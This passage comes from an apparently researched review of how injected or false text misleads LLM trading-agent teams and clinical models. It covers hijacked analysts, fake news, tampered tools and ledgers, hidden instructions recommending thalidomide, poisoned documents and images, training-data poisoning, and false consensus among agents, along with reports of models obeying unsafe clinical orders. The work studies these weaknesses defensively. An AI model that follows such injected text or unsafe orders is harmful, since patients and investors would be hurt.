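| Centralised | 1 | 5.6% | 23.6% | 55.7% | 61.6% |

With GPT-4.1, the attacker's success rose with the score when the goal was a sale, as predicted. When the attacker used false news to get GPT-4.1 agents to buy, the vote did worst.

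The assumption that a revision round would dilute a false report also failed. In a second set of runs on Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, false news meant to trigger a sale succeeded on 29.0% of days in the hybrid team and 16.7% in the centralised one. Na and colleagues think the revision round spread the false report to the other analysts.

The score was devised after the results were known and is presented as a heuristic. It correlates strongly with average success across the four topologies (0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen3), but a strong correlation is easy to obtain with only four points. Across the 240 individual combinations of model, attack, asset, direction and topology, the correlation falls to 0.18. An engineer could use the score to decide what to test, but not to conclude that a design is safe.

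Teams followed the attacker less often than a single agent did. A single GPT-4.1 agent with the same inputs moved to the attacker's "buy" on 70.2% of days, compared with 29.1–48.1% for the four teams. With Qwen3, the rates were 87.9% for the single agent and 60.1–82.2% for the teams, so the worst team did only slightly better than the single agent.

### One corrupted vote out of three

A small calculation explains how a majority vote can be almost immune in one direction and weak in the other. Suppose three analysts vote and two votes decide. Each honest analyst has a probability $q = 0.2$ of favouring the attacker's target on its own, independently of the others. Without corruption, the target wins if two or three analysts happen to favour it:

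$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4\%$$

Now an attacker controls one analyst, which always votes for the target. The attacker needs only one of the two honest analysts to agree:

$$1-(1-q)^2 = 1 - 0.64 = 36\%$$

The target wins more than three times as often, even though honest agents are still the majority. To compare this with the attack success rate that Na and colleagues use, we have to exclude the cases in which the target would have won anyway, which gives $(0.36-0.104)/(1-0.104)$, or 28.6%.

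The result depends heavily on $q$. If honest analysts favour the target only 1% of the time, a corrupted voter wins about 2% of votes. The attacks aimed at a sale probably failed for this reason, since the clean vote produced only one "sell" in 305 decisions. By contrast, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying on 44.6% of the days that counted. The false-news attack succeeded on 44.2%, almost exactly the share on which an honest analyst's vote could support it. If the honest votes were independent, 44.6% would correspond to a $q$ of about 0.26.

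Real analysts' votes are correlated because they look at the same company on the same day. If the two honest analysts always voted alike, the corrupted one could never change the outcome, and the target would still win 20% of votes. But their agreement would not protect the vote from a false article that both of them read.

The calculation also assumes perfect control over the corrupted analyst. If the analyst voted for the target only 80% of the time, the target's share would fall from 36% to 29.6%. Na and colleagues found that control was imperfect. Corrupting two of the three analysts should guarantee a majority, yet success with false news or injected posts rose only to 68.7%. With hijacked objectives, it rose only from 9.5% to 12.9%, so those analysts must often have voted for something other than "buy".

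### How much of the message gets through

A changed decision shows that a false message got through, but not how much each agent weakened it on the way. Sua and colleagues measured this using the numerical forecasts that agents attach to their reports. Their belief shift is the average difference between an agent's forecasts with and without the attack:

$$B = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,\,t}\left(a_{i,t} - c_{i,t}\right)$$

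Here, $a_{i,t}$ and $c_{i,t}$ are the agent's attacked and clean forecasts for asset $i$ at time $t$, and the sum runs over all $N$ assets and $T$ decision times. A negative value means the attack made the agent more pessimistic. The researchers calculated this value for the social-media analyst, which read the false posts, and for the coordinator, which combined that analyst's report with those of the news and fundamentals analysts.

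The researchers ran the team on GPT-4o-mini, with Apple shares in November 2021 as the test case. One attacker wrote only negative posts. The researchers raised the number of these posts, which made up between 15% and 75% of what the social-media analyst read. Each reported result is an average of five runs.

| Share of posts that were false | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
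| Social-media analyst | −0.78 | −1.08 | −1.20 | −1.29 | −1.41 |
| Coordinator | −0.41 | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.59 |
| Single agent, no team | −1.15 | −1.36 | −1.42 | −1.49 | −1.39 |

The coordinator damped the shift, moving about half as far as the analyst, but a plain average of three reports, two of them unaffected, would have passed on only a third. If the forecasts share a scale, the coordinator gave the corrupted report more than an equal share of weight. The table also shows that the attacker gained little from using more posts, since 15% of the posts produced more than half of the largest shift.

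Damping did not occur with every attacker. When the false posts were randomly positive or negative, the coordinator's forecasts shifted slightly more than the analyst's at every level (+0.36 against +0.28 at the highest). These shifts were small, but a signed average can understate how much the forecasts moved, because optimistic errors on some days cancel pessimistic errors on others.

A variant with three coordinators suggests that an agent that never reads the tainted report can damp the attack in a way that another agent reading the same report can't. Each coordinator combined a different pair of the analysts' subjects, so one left out social media. Under the negative attack, two coordinators shifted by 0.37 to 0.76, and the third, presumably the one without social media, by no more than 0.04. Their combined view moved by 0.31–0.41, less than the ordinary coordinator's did.

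Sua and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and concluded that single agents are the most brittle design. Their results for belief shift support this, but which design lost more in returns depended on the share of false posts. When 15% of posts were false, the single Qwen agent lost 4.5 percentage points and the ordinary team lost 1.5. At 75%, the single agent lost 4.7 points and the team lost 6.1.

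Sua and colleagues tested only one stock over one month, which is limited evidence. Apple's shares rose that month, so pushing the team towards selling was bound to look costly. In a falling market, the same posts might have saved money. GPT-4o-mini's training data also extend past November 2021, so they may have included how the month turned out. Sua and colleagues argue that testing more stocks would mainly narrow the uncertainty without changing how the message spreads. Na and colleagues' results across five assets are evidence against this. With a hijacked market analyst and one decision agent, they could turn 41% of Nvidia decisions and 91% of Tesla decisions into sales.

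### Summary against debate

Wang and Saxena also tested their false passages on teams of agents, using one passage of each type on eight stocks with five repetitions. In the linear team, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. In the star team, three analysts report to an aggregator, and the trader acts on the aggregator's assessment. In the debate team, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the full record.

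| False passage | Single agent | Linear | Star | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Opinion claim | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Selected evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| False indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

The false story appeared in some agent's intermediate output in every run, whatever the topology. The topologies differed in what reached the trader. In the star, the aggregator combined the claim with the other assessments in a hedged summary, and the trader usually declined to act on it. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another, and the trader received a record in which three analysts seemed to agree. With selected evidence, the debate was more vulnerable than a single agent.

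Wang and Saxena also forged a statement that the analysts had reached a consensus, expecting it to work well in the debate. In a separate test on six stocks, the attack already succeeded there 97% of the time without the statement, so adding it could raise the rate only slightly, to 100%.

The star's 9% may make it look more resistant to corrupted messages than it is. On seven of the eight stocks, the single agent's clean decision was to hold. A team that always held would have scored 12.5% on this test, or 0% if judged against its own clean decisions. When Wang and Saxena judged each team that way, the star scored 9.5%, the linear team 31% and the debate 83.5%. The star also made the same clean decisions as the single agent, so it is unlikely that it simply trades much less. But the experiment contained no true breaking story that the team should have acted on, so we don't know whether the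 star can tell a doubtful claim from a sound one or whether its summaries weaken all news equally.

The star also differs from the centralised team in the August study, although their diagrams look similar. The star's trader receives the analysts' reports through an aggregator, whereas the centralised decision agent reads them directly. The star was tested with false text but not with a hijacked analyst, the attack that succeeded most often against the centralised team. The two studies also count success differently, so the 9% and 56% figures do not measure the same thing.

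### Flipped decisions and lost money

A high success rate doesn't necessarily mean a large loss. Na and colleagues measured the financial effect of each successful attack by changing only that day's decision in a simulated $100,000 account. The account is always entirely in one asset or entirely in cash.

| Attack | Average effect per attempt | Median effect per success |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive researcher | −$60 | $0 |
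| Compromised risk manager | −$43 | $0 |
| Injected posts | −$30 | $0 |
| False news | +$4 | $0 |
| Hijacked trader | +$40 | −$85 |

The many zeros come from the account's rules. Changing "hold" to "buy" does nothing if the account already holds the asset, and changing "hold" to "sell" does nothing if it holds only cash. The compromised risk manager changed almost every decision it could, but at least half of those changes moved no money. The hijacked trader's results are different, probably because its attack always reverses a purchase or a sale. A typical successful attack cost $85, but a few lucky days pulled the average result above zero.

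Repeated attacks did more damage, especially to the voting team. Without an attack, its return over the quarter was 12.27 percentage points higher than that of an investor who bought each asset and kept it. When false news pushed it to buy, that lead shrank to 0.27 points. The centralised team's lead fell from 5.37 points to 1.37. The voting team's large lead probably came from holding mostly cash, which beats owning the assets only when prices fall. Only 11 of its 305 decisions without an attack were purchases. When the attack made it buy, it lost the advantage of holding cash and earned roughly what the market earned.

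Risk-adjusted measures can also mislead, because they can improve even when an attack lowers returns. When Sua and colleagues attacked TradingAgents with their negative posts, the return fell by about two percentage points, but the Sharpe ratio, which divides return by its fluctuation, rose. The attacked team traded more cautiously, and its account fluctuated less.

### Corrupted tools and ledgers

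Agents also depend on inputs that other agents don't write, such as a price from a data tool or a list of current holdings. Yan and colleagues corrupted these inputs for the two agents already described, one that chooses its own tools and one that follows a fixed sequence. Both agents work alone, but most teams rely on the same kinds of tools and records.

In one test, a tampered data tool reported that Microsoft had fallen by 61% and Apple by 60%. The agent that chooses its own tools treated this as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the tool reported a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it made no trades because, according to its reasoning, it still owned the nine Apple shares it had just sold. Its account of its own holdings was now wrong, even though nobody had tampered with it.

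Three further attacks changed the agents' prompts, their stored trading history, or the holdings that they read before each decision.

| What the attacker changed | Agent choosing its own tools: clean return | Attacked | Fixed-sequence agent: clean return | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Stored trading history | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Reported holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

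The fixed sequence limited the damage from a corrupted prompt. The other agent went from 47 trades to 391 in the month and at one point had nearly all its money in one stock.

The fixed sequence was a liability when the holdings data was false. The corrupted reading always showed that the agent owned the target shares, so its rebalancing step kept selling some. The account permitted short selling, so the repeated sales built a growing bet against the shares while the market rose. The account began with $5,000 and ended with about $1,929. The agent that chooses its own tools received the opposite error, a holding of zero, and kept buying. Its return rose, but its largest position also grew, from 39% of the account to 63%.

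No debate or vote would catch this error if every agent reads the same ledger. A hard limit can fail too. The $100,000 account from the earlier example has a 10% cap on any single holding and actually holds $10,000 of the manufacturer's shares, so the software should refuse to buy more. If the ledger shows zero, the software will apply the cap correctly to a false number and approve another $10,000.

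Yan and colleagues ran each attack over one month of past prices, without trading costs, so the 61% loss reflects one rising market and an account that allowed heavy short selling. The attacks also require access to the firm's tools or files, which someone posting on social media does not have. An accidental fault could have the same effect, though. If a broker's connection kept returning yesterday's holdings, the fixed-sequence agent would have no data showing that its last sale had gone through.

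## How does injected text change a clinical model's recommendation?

A trading agent reads mostly public text, while a clinical model may read private records, published research and whatever the patient types. False text can reach the clinical model through any of these sources.

| Route | How false text could get in |
|---|---|
| Patient messages | The patient repeats a rumour, or malicious software alters the message on its way to the model |
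| Outside records | A letter or discharge note from another hospital contains a mistake or a forgery |
| Copied notes | A clinician carries an old error into a new note |
| Retrieved documents | A search returns a fake guideline or an altered research paper |
| Images | Someone hides words in a scan that the model can read and a radiologist can't see |
| Third-party tools | A plug-in or outside database returns false text |

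Digital Health Insights warns that as AI takes over more documentation, an honest error in a note could spread into discharge instructions that nobody checks closely. Most experiments, however, have tested text written to mislead the model.

### Hidden text in a patient's message

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025, JAMA Network Open) tested whether hidden text in a simulated patient's message could make three small commercial models give unsafe recommendations. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, each a dialogue of six turns. At the third turn, the patient asked for treatment and a program added the hidden text to the request. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. They ran every scenario on each model three times with the hidden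 text and three times without it, which gave 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls.

The hidden text varied with the danger of the product it promoted. For red ginseng, it used the patient's details to make the product seem reasonable. For most of the more dangerous drugs, it cited invented research or guidelines. In one scenario, the patient was pregnant and nauseous, and the text promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

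| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (Google) | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Only 4 of the 108 control dialogues produced unsafe advice at turn 4. The patient asked about safety at turn 5, and the last column suggests that the model often does not withdraw its advice after such a question. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

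The paper gives a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for its most dangerous scenarios. But it lists five such scenarios, or 45 dialogues, so it seems to have swapped this figure with the one for the next most dangerous category, 93.3% (42 of 45). The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, with five runs each. The attack succeeded in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the control runs produced unsafe advice. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, so the test shows that the attack can work on these models, but it has too few runs to rank them.

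In the flagship test, code in the patient's browser, of the kind a malicious extension might contain, intercepted the first message, added hidden text and sent the altered version to the model. This is technically possible, but an attacker who can rewrite outgoing messages in a browser can often rewrite the replies on the screen too, and would then not need to fool the model.

It also helped the attacker that the text arrived inside the patient's own message, because the model had no sign that it came from anyone else. A poisoned guideline would instead arrive as a document to be read. Lee, Jun and colleagues argue that retrieved documents and health records could carry similar attacks, but they didn't test those routes. Their simulation also didn't include a clinician who might have questioned the advice. The 94.4% figure therefore applies to a patient who uses a small general-purpose model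 without a clinician and whose messages an attacker can already alter.

### Serious harm and lesser failures

A model can follow an injected instruction without endangering anyone, for example by citing a fake source in support of harmless advice. To separate such cases from dangerous ones, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, grade each response from 0 to 4 by the severity of the harm it could cause. Their Clinical Harm Event Rate is the share of attacks that reach a chosen grade:

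$$\text{CHER}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s_i \geq k]$$

Here, $s_i$ is the severity of the response to attack $i$, and $N$ is the number of attacks. The main measure uses a threshold of $k=3$, which counts only serious harm. The benchmark's attack success rate uses the same scale with a threshold of 2, so it also includes moderate harm. Neither rate measures whether the attack changed the model's answer, so they aren't comparable with the success rates for trading agents.

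The benchmark covers instructions in the user's message and instructions in a retrieved document, such as a fake guideline update. These are the results for five of its 13 models, without added defences:

| Model | User's message: moderate or worse | User's message: serious | Retrieved document: moderate or worse | Retrieved document: serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
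| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Attacks using a poisoned document succeeded 59.4% of the time against both Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but Llama gave seriously harmful answers in 37.5% of cases and Qwen in 1.6%. A hospital that compared only the success rates would think the two were equally safe. Medical training did not reliably help. Of the two medical models, MedGemma and Meditron, Meditron did worse than all three general-purpose models in every column of the results table.

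Differences in the questions used may partly explain why retrieved documents appear less dangerous than user messages in the table. Lee, Jang and Choi built the message attacks from medical exam questions and the document attacks from questions about research evidence.

The absolute rates are also uncertain. A language model graded the responses, and 27% of its gradings were unusable. The benchmark counts those responses as unsafe, which may exaggerate the harm. The grader, Qwen-2.5-72B, also helped build the benchmark and is one of the models in the table. Two clinicians agreed fairly well with each other on 300 responses, but that doesn't show that the grader agrees with clinicians. The test set contains only 67 message attacks and 64 document attacks, so Qwen-2.5-32B's 1.6% is a single response. All 13 are open models from 2025 or earlier.

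### One false sentence in an exam question

More recent models did better on some tests, but one false sentence could still mislead them. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) took 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and added a sentence supporting a wrong answer. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered correctly without the sentence and incorrectly with it. In one example, a false threshold attributed to an official source led a model to choose the wrong treatment for melanoma, a skin cancer.

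Across 11 configurations, some of them the same model at different reasoning efforts, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The attack success rate was 51.5%. In most of the successful attacks, the model switched to the answer that the false sentence supported, so the sentence usually did more than distract it.

| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy without false sentence | Attack success rate |
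|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 74.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 81.3% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 83.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal | 71.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium | 77.6% | 54.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on the original questions, but the false sentence misled it far more often than it misled GPT-5.4. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly harder to mislead (Claude's rate fell from 42.6% to 39.9%), but it made both Gemini models easier to mislead. A Gemini model wrote the false sentences, but this doesn't seem to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled so often. Its rate hardly changed (63.8% to 63.0%) when Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write them instead for a sample of 600 questions.

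A model that changes a correct answer after a sentence is added to the question isn't always making a mistake. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the altered questions and judged that the original answer was still clearly correct in 84% of them. In the rest, the added sentence may have been a fair reason to change the answer.

The panel also reviewed 89 responses from three strong model configurations and found that 34 (38.2%) had accepted the false claim, reached a wrong answer and could cause serious harm. Wrong answers made up a larger share of this sample (75 of 89) than of the benchmark as a whole, so 38.2% is not an estimate of how often a false sentence leads to serious harm. A more useful figure is the share of wrong answers that were potentially serious, which was 45%.

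Zhou and colleagues also gave the models a supporting sentence for every option, including a true one for the correct answer. Average accuracy returned to 70.5%, and the attack success rate fell to 18.7%. That rate stayed below 10% for the stronger commercial models but reached 52% for the worst of the open and medical models. As with the trading agents, false text did less damage when the input also contained evidence against it.

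### Why a clinician's wording is persuasive

In *MedMisBench*, false sentences presented as a patient's own belief succeeded 18.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those presented as a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure. The same kind of claim stated as plain fact, with no source, succeeded 65.2% of the time. An official label therefore added only about four percentage points, and most of the gap between official and patient sources came from the models discounting what patients said.

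Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, found a similar pattern when they put false recommendations into discharge notes and other text. One note advised drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. eMarketer's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports that models accepted the false claim 32% of the time across all the original prompts. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that models repeated myths taken from Reddit only 9% of the time, and made more errors when the prompt included an endorsement from a senior clinician.

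Susceptibility varied widely between models, reaching 63.6% for the worst, and OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible. eMarketer reports that the study covered nine models, while Science-Based Medicine reports 20.

In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, argues that a claim's wording affects these models' answers more than its accuracy does. This may be because formal medical writing in training data is usually correct, so models learn to treat the style as a sign of reliability. The studies measured only the models' answers, so they can't confirm this explanation.

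A simpler explanation is that a false clinical statement looks like the evidence the model is supposed to use, so it doesn't have to override the operator's instructions as a command does. This explanation also applies to trading agents.

The content of the false claim matters too. In MedMisBench, invented exceptions to a treatment rule succeeded 64.1% of the time and false thresholds 60.9%, compared with 20.9% for striking but irrelevant details. Suppose a patient has a bacterial infection and the standard treatment is penicillin. If the false claim is that the patient has no fever, the temperature chart can contradict it. But if the claim is that penicillin is unsafe above a certain creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function), the patient's results can only show whether the invented rule applies, not whether it is true. The model has to recognize that the rule is false, and real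 medicine has so many exceptions that an invented one can look ordinary.

A detailed patient record therefore gives much less protection against false statements about medicine than against false statements about the patient.

The evidence that clinical wording works better than commands is still mostly indirect. Wang and Saxena compared the two on a trading agent, but neither MPIB nor MedMisBench compares them for clinical models. The browser attack also shows that hidden instructions can succeed when they appear to come from the user, especially when invented research supports them. Clinical wording probably helps an attacker most in records and retrieved documents, where a command would look out of place.

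The models' tendency to discount patients' claims could also cause harm. If a patient correctly reports a drug allergy that is missing from the record, a model might ignore the warning. Every claim that MedMisBench added in the patient's voice was false, so its 18.5% figure doesn't measure whether the models can distinguish a patient's mistake from a useful correction.

### Invented details and unsafe orders

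In an earlier Mount Sinai study from August 2025, Omar, Sorin and colleagues put fabricated details into 300 clinical cases and gave them to six models. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reported that the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in up to 83% of cases. A short warning reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. These rates measure how often models accept a false detail, not how often their recommendations change, since a model could describe an invented disease at length and still order the right tests.

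A Mount Sinai study published in September 2026 tested decisions more directly, using unsafe orders. In an example described by UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, the model is asked to skip recommended blood tests to save work. It then chooses among four actions, including obeying, keeping the tests and asking a clinician for help. Some versions added pressure, such as urgency or a supervisor's order. Others added one of three short reminders to verify or escalate an unsafe request.

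The 20 models made harmful choices 16.6% of the time without a reminder and 10.1% with one. Nineteen of the 20 improved. The averages hide a large difference between the two kinds of case, which a preprint of the study, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, reports separately:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Harmful choices without reminder | Harmful choices with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
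| Written for the study | 501 | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Adapted from real discharge records | 100 | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All cases | 601 | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The overall rate is low mainly because five-sixths of the cases were written for the study. In the cases adapted from real records, the models made a harmful choice almost half the time without a reminder and about a quarter of the time with one. A similar warning in MedMisBench reduced attack success by 10 to 14 percentage points on three models, but many attacks still succeeded.

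Orders from an authority and promises that someone else would take responsibility produced the most harmful choices. But this pressure may have added little to the effect of the request itself. An earlier preprint, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, reports a rate of 14.3–16.0% for neutral prompts without a reminder, only slightly below the overall rate of 16.6%.

The study produced more than 10 million outputs by repeating 601 cases, 501 of which were variations on 50 templates. Market Business News reported that the models' answers stayed in the same category in only 80.4% of the sets of ten repeated runs, so one safe answer is poor evidence that the next will be safe. It also described the models as open-weight (anyone can download them), but the preprint lists proprietary ones as well, so it is unclear how far the results apply to commercial products.

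Text can also influence a recommendation without being false or giving an order. In another Mount Sinai study, researchers placed a clearly labelled drug advertisement before a clinical case. According to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026), 12 models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 30% of their responses. The advertisements did not increase recommendations for drugs that lacked supporting evidence, so the answers could still be medically reasonable. A clinician who checked only whether the drug was suitable would have no reason to suspect that an advertisement had affected the choice.

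### Images and training data

Some of the earliest medical attacks used models that developers have since replaced, but newer, more capable models are also vulnerable. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), based on research from 2024, showed that malicious prompts could change GPT-4's medical recommendations. GPT-5 recommended thalidomide in all five browser attacks, and false sentences overturned more than a third of GPT-5.4's correct answers.

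Images can carry instructions too. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four models that read both images and text, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They hid instructions, some too faint for a clinician to notice, in medical images, and all four models were vulnerable. The attacks in MPIB and MedMisBench use only text, so their results don't show whether newer models resist instructions hidden in images.

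An attacker can also corrupt the text a model learns from, which leaves nothing suspicious in the patient's record. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, trained small models on text that contained medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the training text was enough to make a model produce more harmful medical statements. This attack is slower than injecting text because a developer must first collect the false text and train a new model on it, and the attacker can't choose which patient it will affect. But the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those scores would not have detected the problem.

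## Do teams of clinical agents catch the corruption or spread it?

Designers of clinical agent teams hope that the other agents will outvote one that makes a mistake. Outvoting works well only if the agents' mistakes are independent, meaning that one agent's error doesn't make another's more likely. A false sentence in a shared record can mislead several agents at once, so their mistakes are no longer independent.

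### Five votes and one shared note

Suppose five agents decide by majority vote, each is wrong with probability $e$, and any agents that are wrong choose the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, the team is wrong whenever at least three agents are:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}e^k(1-e)^{5-k}$$

If each of the five agents is wrong 20% of the time ($e = 0.2$), this gives a team error rate of $0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003$, or about 5.8%.

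If the record contains a false note that misleads each agent with probability 0.6, the same formula gives $0.3456 + 0.2592 + 0.0778$, or about a 68% chance that the majority is wrong. A single agent would be wrong only 60% of the time, so voting makes an error more likely, and adding agents raises the chance further, to 79% with 15 agents. Voting would still help against a weaker note. One that misled each agent 40% of the time would mislead a majority of five only 32% of the time.

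This calculation assumes that the agents react to the note independently once they have read it. If they always reacted alike, perhaps because they all ran on the same model, the vote would only repeat one agent's answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

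Here $\bar{X}$ is the share of agents that are right, $p$ is each agent's chance of being right, $N$ is the number of agents, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between pairs of agents. If the agents are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the last bracket disappears. By this measure, $N$ correlated agents are equivalent to only $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, five agents are equivalent to 1.7 independent agents, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two.

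### What one passage did to two clinical teams

Sakib and colleagues measured how far real teams fall short of this hope. They took 591 questions from the later stages of the US medical licensing examination and added a passage to each record arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. They tested eight kinds of passage on MDAgents, MedAgents and a single model. The table gives the share of correct answers that switched to the attacker's choice. The columns for commands and persuasive notes are simple averages across kinds of passage.

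| System | Two commands | Six persuasive notes | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, single model | 42% | 24% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MDAgents | 32% | 25% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MedAgents | 33% | 18% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, single model | 99% | 37% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MDAgents | 98% | 48% | 60.9% |

With Qwen, MDAgents was barely safer than a single model, and the improvement came entirely from one command, whose success rate fell from 79.5% to 57.6%. The persuasive notes worked about as well on the team as on the single model. With Llama, MDAgents was easier to mislead than a single model, entirely because of the persuasive notes. On clean records, MDAgents was no more accurate than the single models. It answered 89.3% of the questions correctly with Qwen, compared with 90.9% for the single model, and 81.4% with Llama, compared with 83.2%.

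False statements succeeded less often against MedAgents. With Qwen, on the hardest set of MedMisBench questions, the rate was 24.6% for MedAgents, 36.1% for MDAgents and 36.7% for the single model. The MedAgents figure comes from a sample of 300 questions. In MedAgents, specialists vote on a joint report and revise it until they agree, which may give them more chances to reject a false statement. The study doesn't test that explanation, and it has no results for MedAgents with Llama, the model on which teamwork did the most harm.

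Sakib and colleagues also examined how individual agents voted in the Llama version of MDAgents. Without an attack, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records. With the injected passage, this happened in almost two-thirds of records, close to the 68% in the worked example, and the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's.

The one-in-five figure suggests that the agents' errors overlapped even before the attack. The single Llama model got 17% of the questions wrong, and five independent agents with that error rate would produce a wrong majority only about 4% of the time. But part of the gap must arise because MDAgents gives easy cases to a single agent and hard ones to the team.

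In the case of the newborn exposed to HIV, every agent could read in the record that a detectable viral load put the baby at high risk. That risk supports giving zidovudine and was a good reason to reject the false note, but MDAgents still recommended reassurance. Notes of this type, which claim that experts agree, changed 38% of MDAgents' correct answers with Qwen and 53% with Llama.

The models usually had the knowledge to recognize that the injected text was false. Sakib and colleagues took records in which a system had followed the injected text and asked the same model to check that text against the patient's findings. The model rejected the text 84–89% of the time. An ordinary discussion doesn't include this separate check, because the agents discuss the whole record with the injected text still in it.

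The shared record explains why the team gave little protection, but not why MDAgents did worse than a single Llama model. On average, a persuasive note misled the single model less than half the time, so a vote among independent agents should have made the note succeed less often. Discussion or the prompts that gave the agents specialist roles may have made them more willing to accept the note.

### Agreement between similar models

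*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *false consensus* for agents that agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. It names two causes. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and agents tend to move towards whatever conclusion the others seem to have reached.

Agents often give the same wrong answer to medical questions even when nobody has tampered with the input. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight first-round answers agreed on 55–59% of the questions in three medical benchmarks, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If eight agents each had an independent 20% chance of being wrong on every question, only about one unanimous answer in 65,000 would be wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder benchmark, the eight answers still agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

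Telling the agents to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved evidence against the answer worked much better, overturning 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones, though most of the wrong answers still remained. A planted document would also be new evidence, but the test doesn't show how often one could overturn a correct consensus.

A hospital that uses models from different companies may still find that they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a benchmark covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the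 best model from each of three companies may therefore give a team less variety than the hospital expects. The same overlap makes a model less useful for reviewing other models' work, since it will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

Different models can also talk one another out of the right answer. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) describes a patient with focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a disease that scars the kidney's filters. Working alone, an OpenAI model ranked this diagnosis first, while models from Google and Anthropic missed it. Working together, the three had settled on lipodystrophy, a disorder of body fat, by the second round, and the OpenAI agent gave up its correct diagnosis in the third. The same study found that combining models from different companies often helps a team find rare diagnoses, so this case shows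 only that amajority can override a correct minority.

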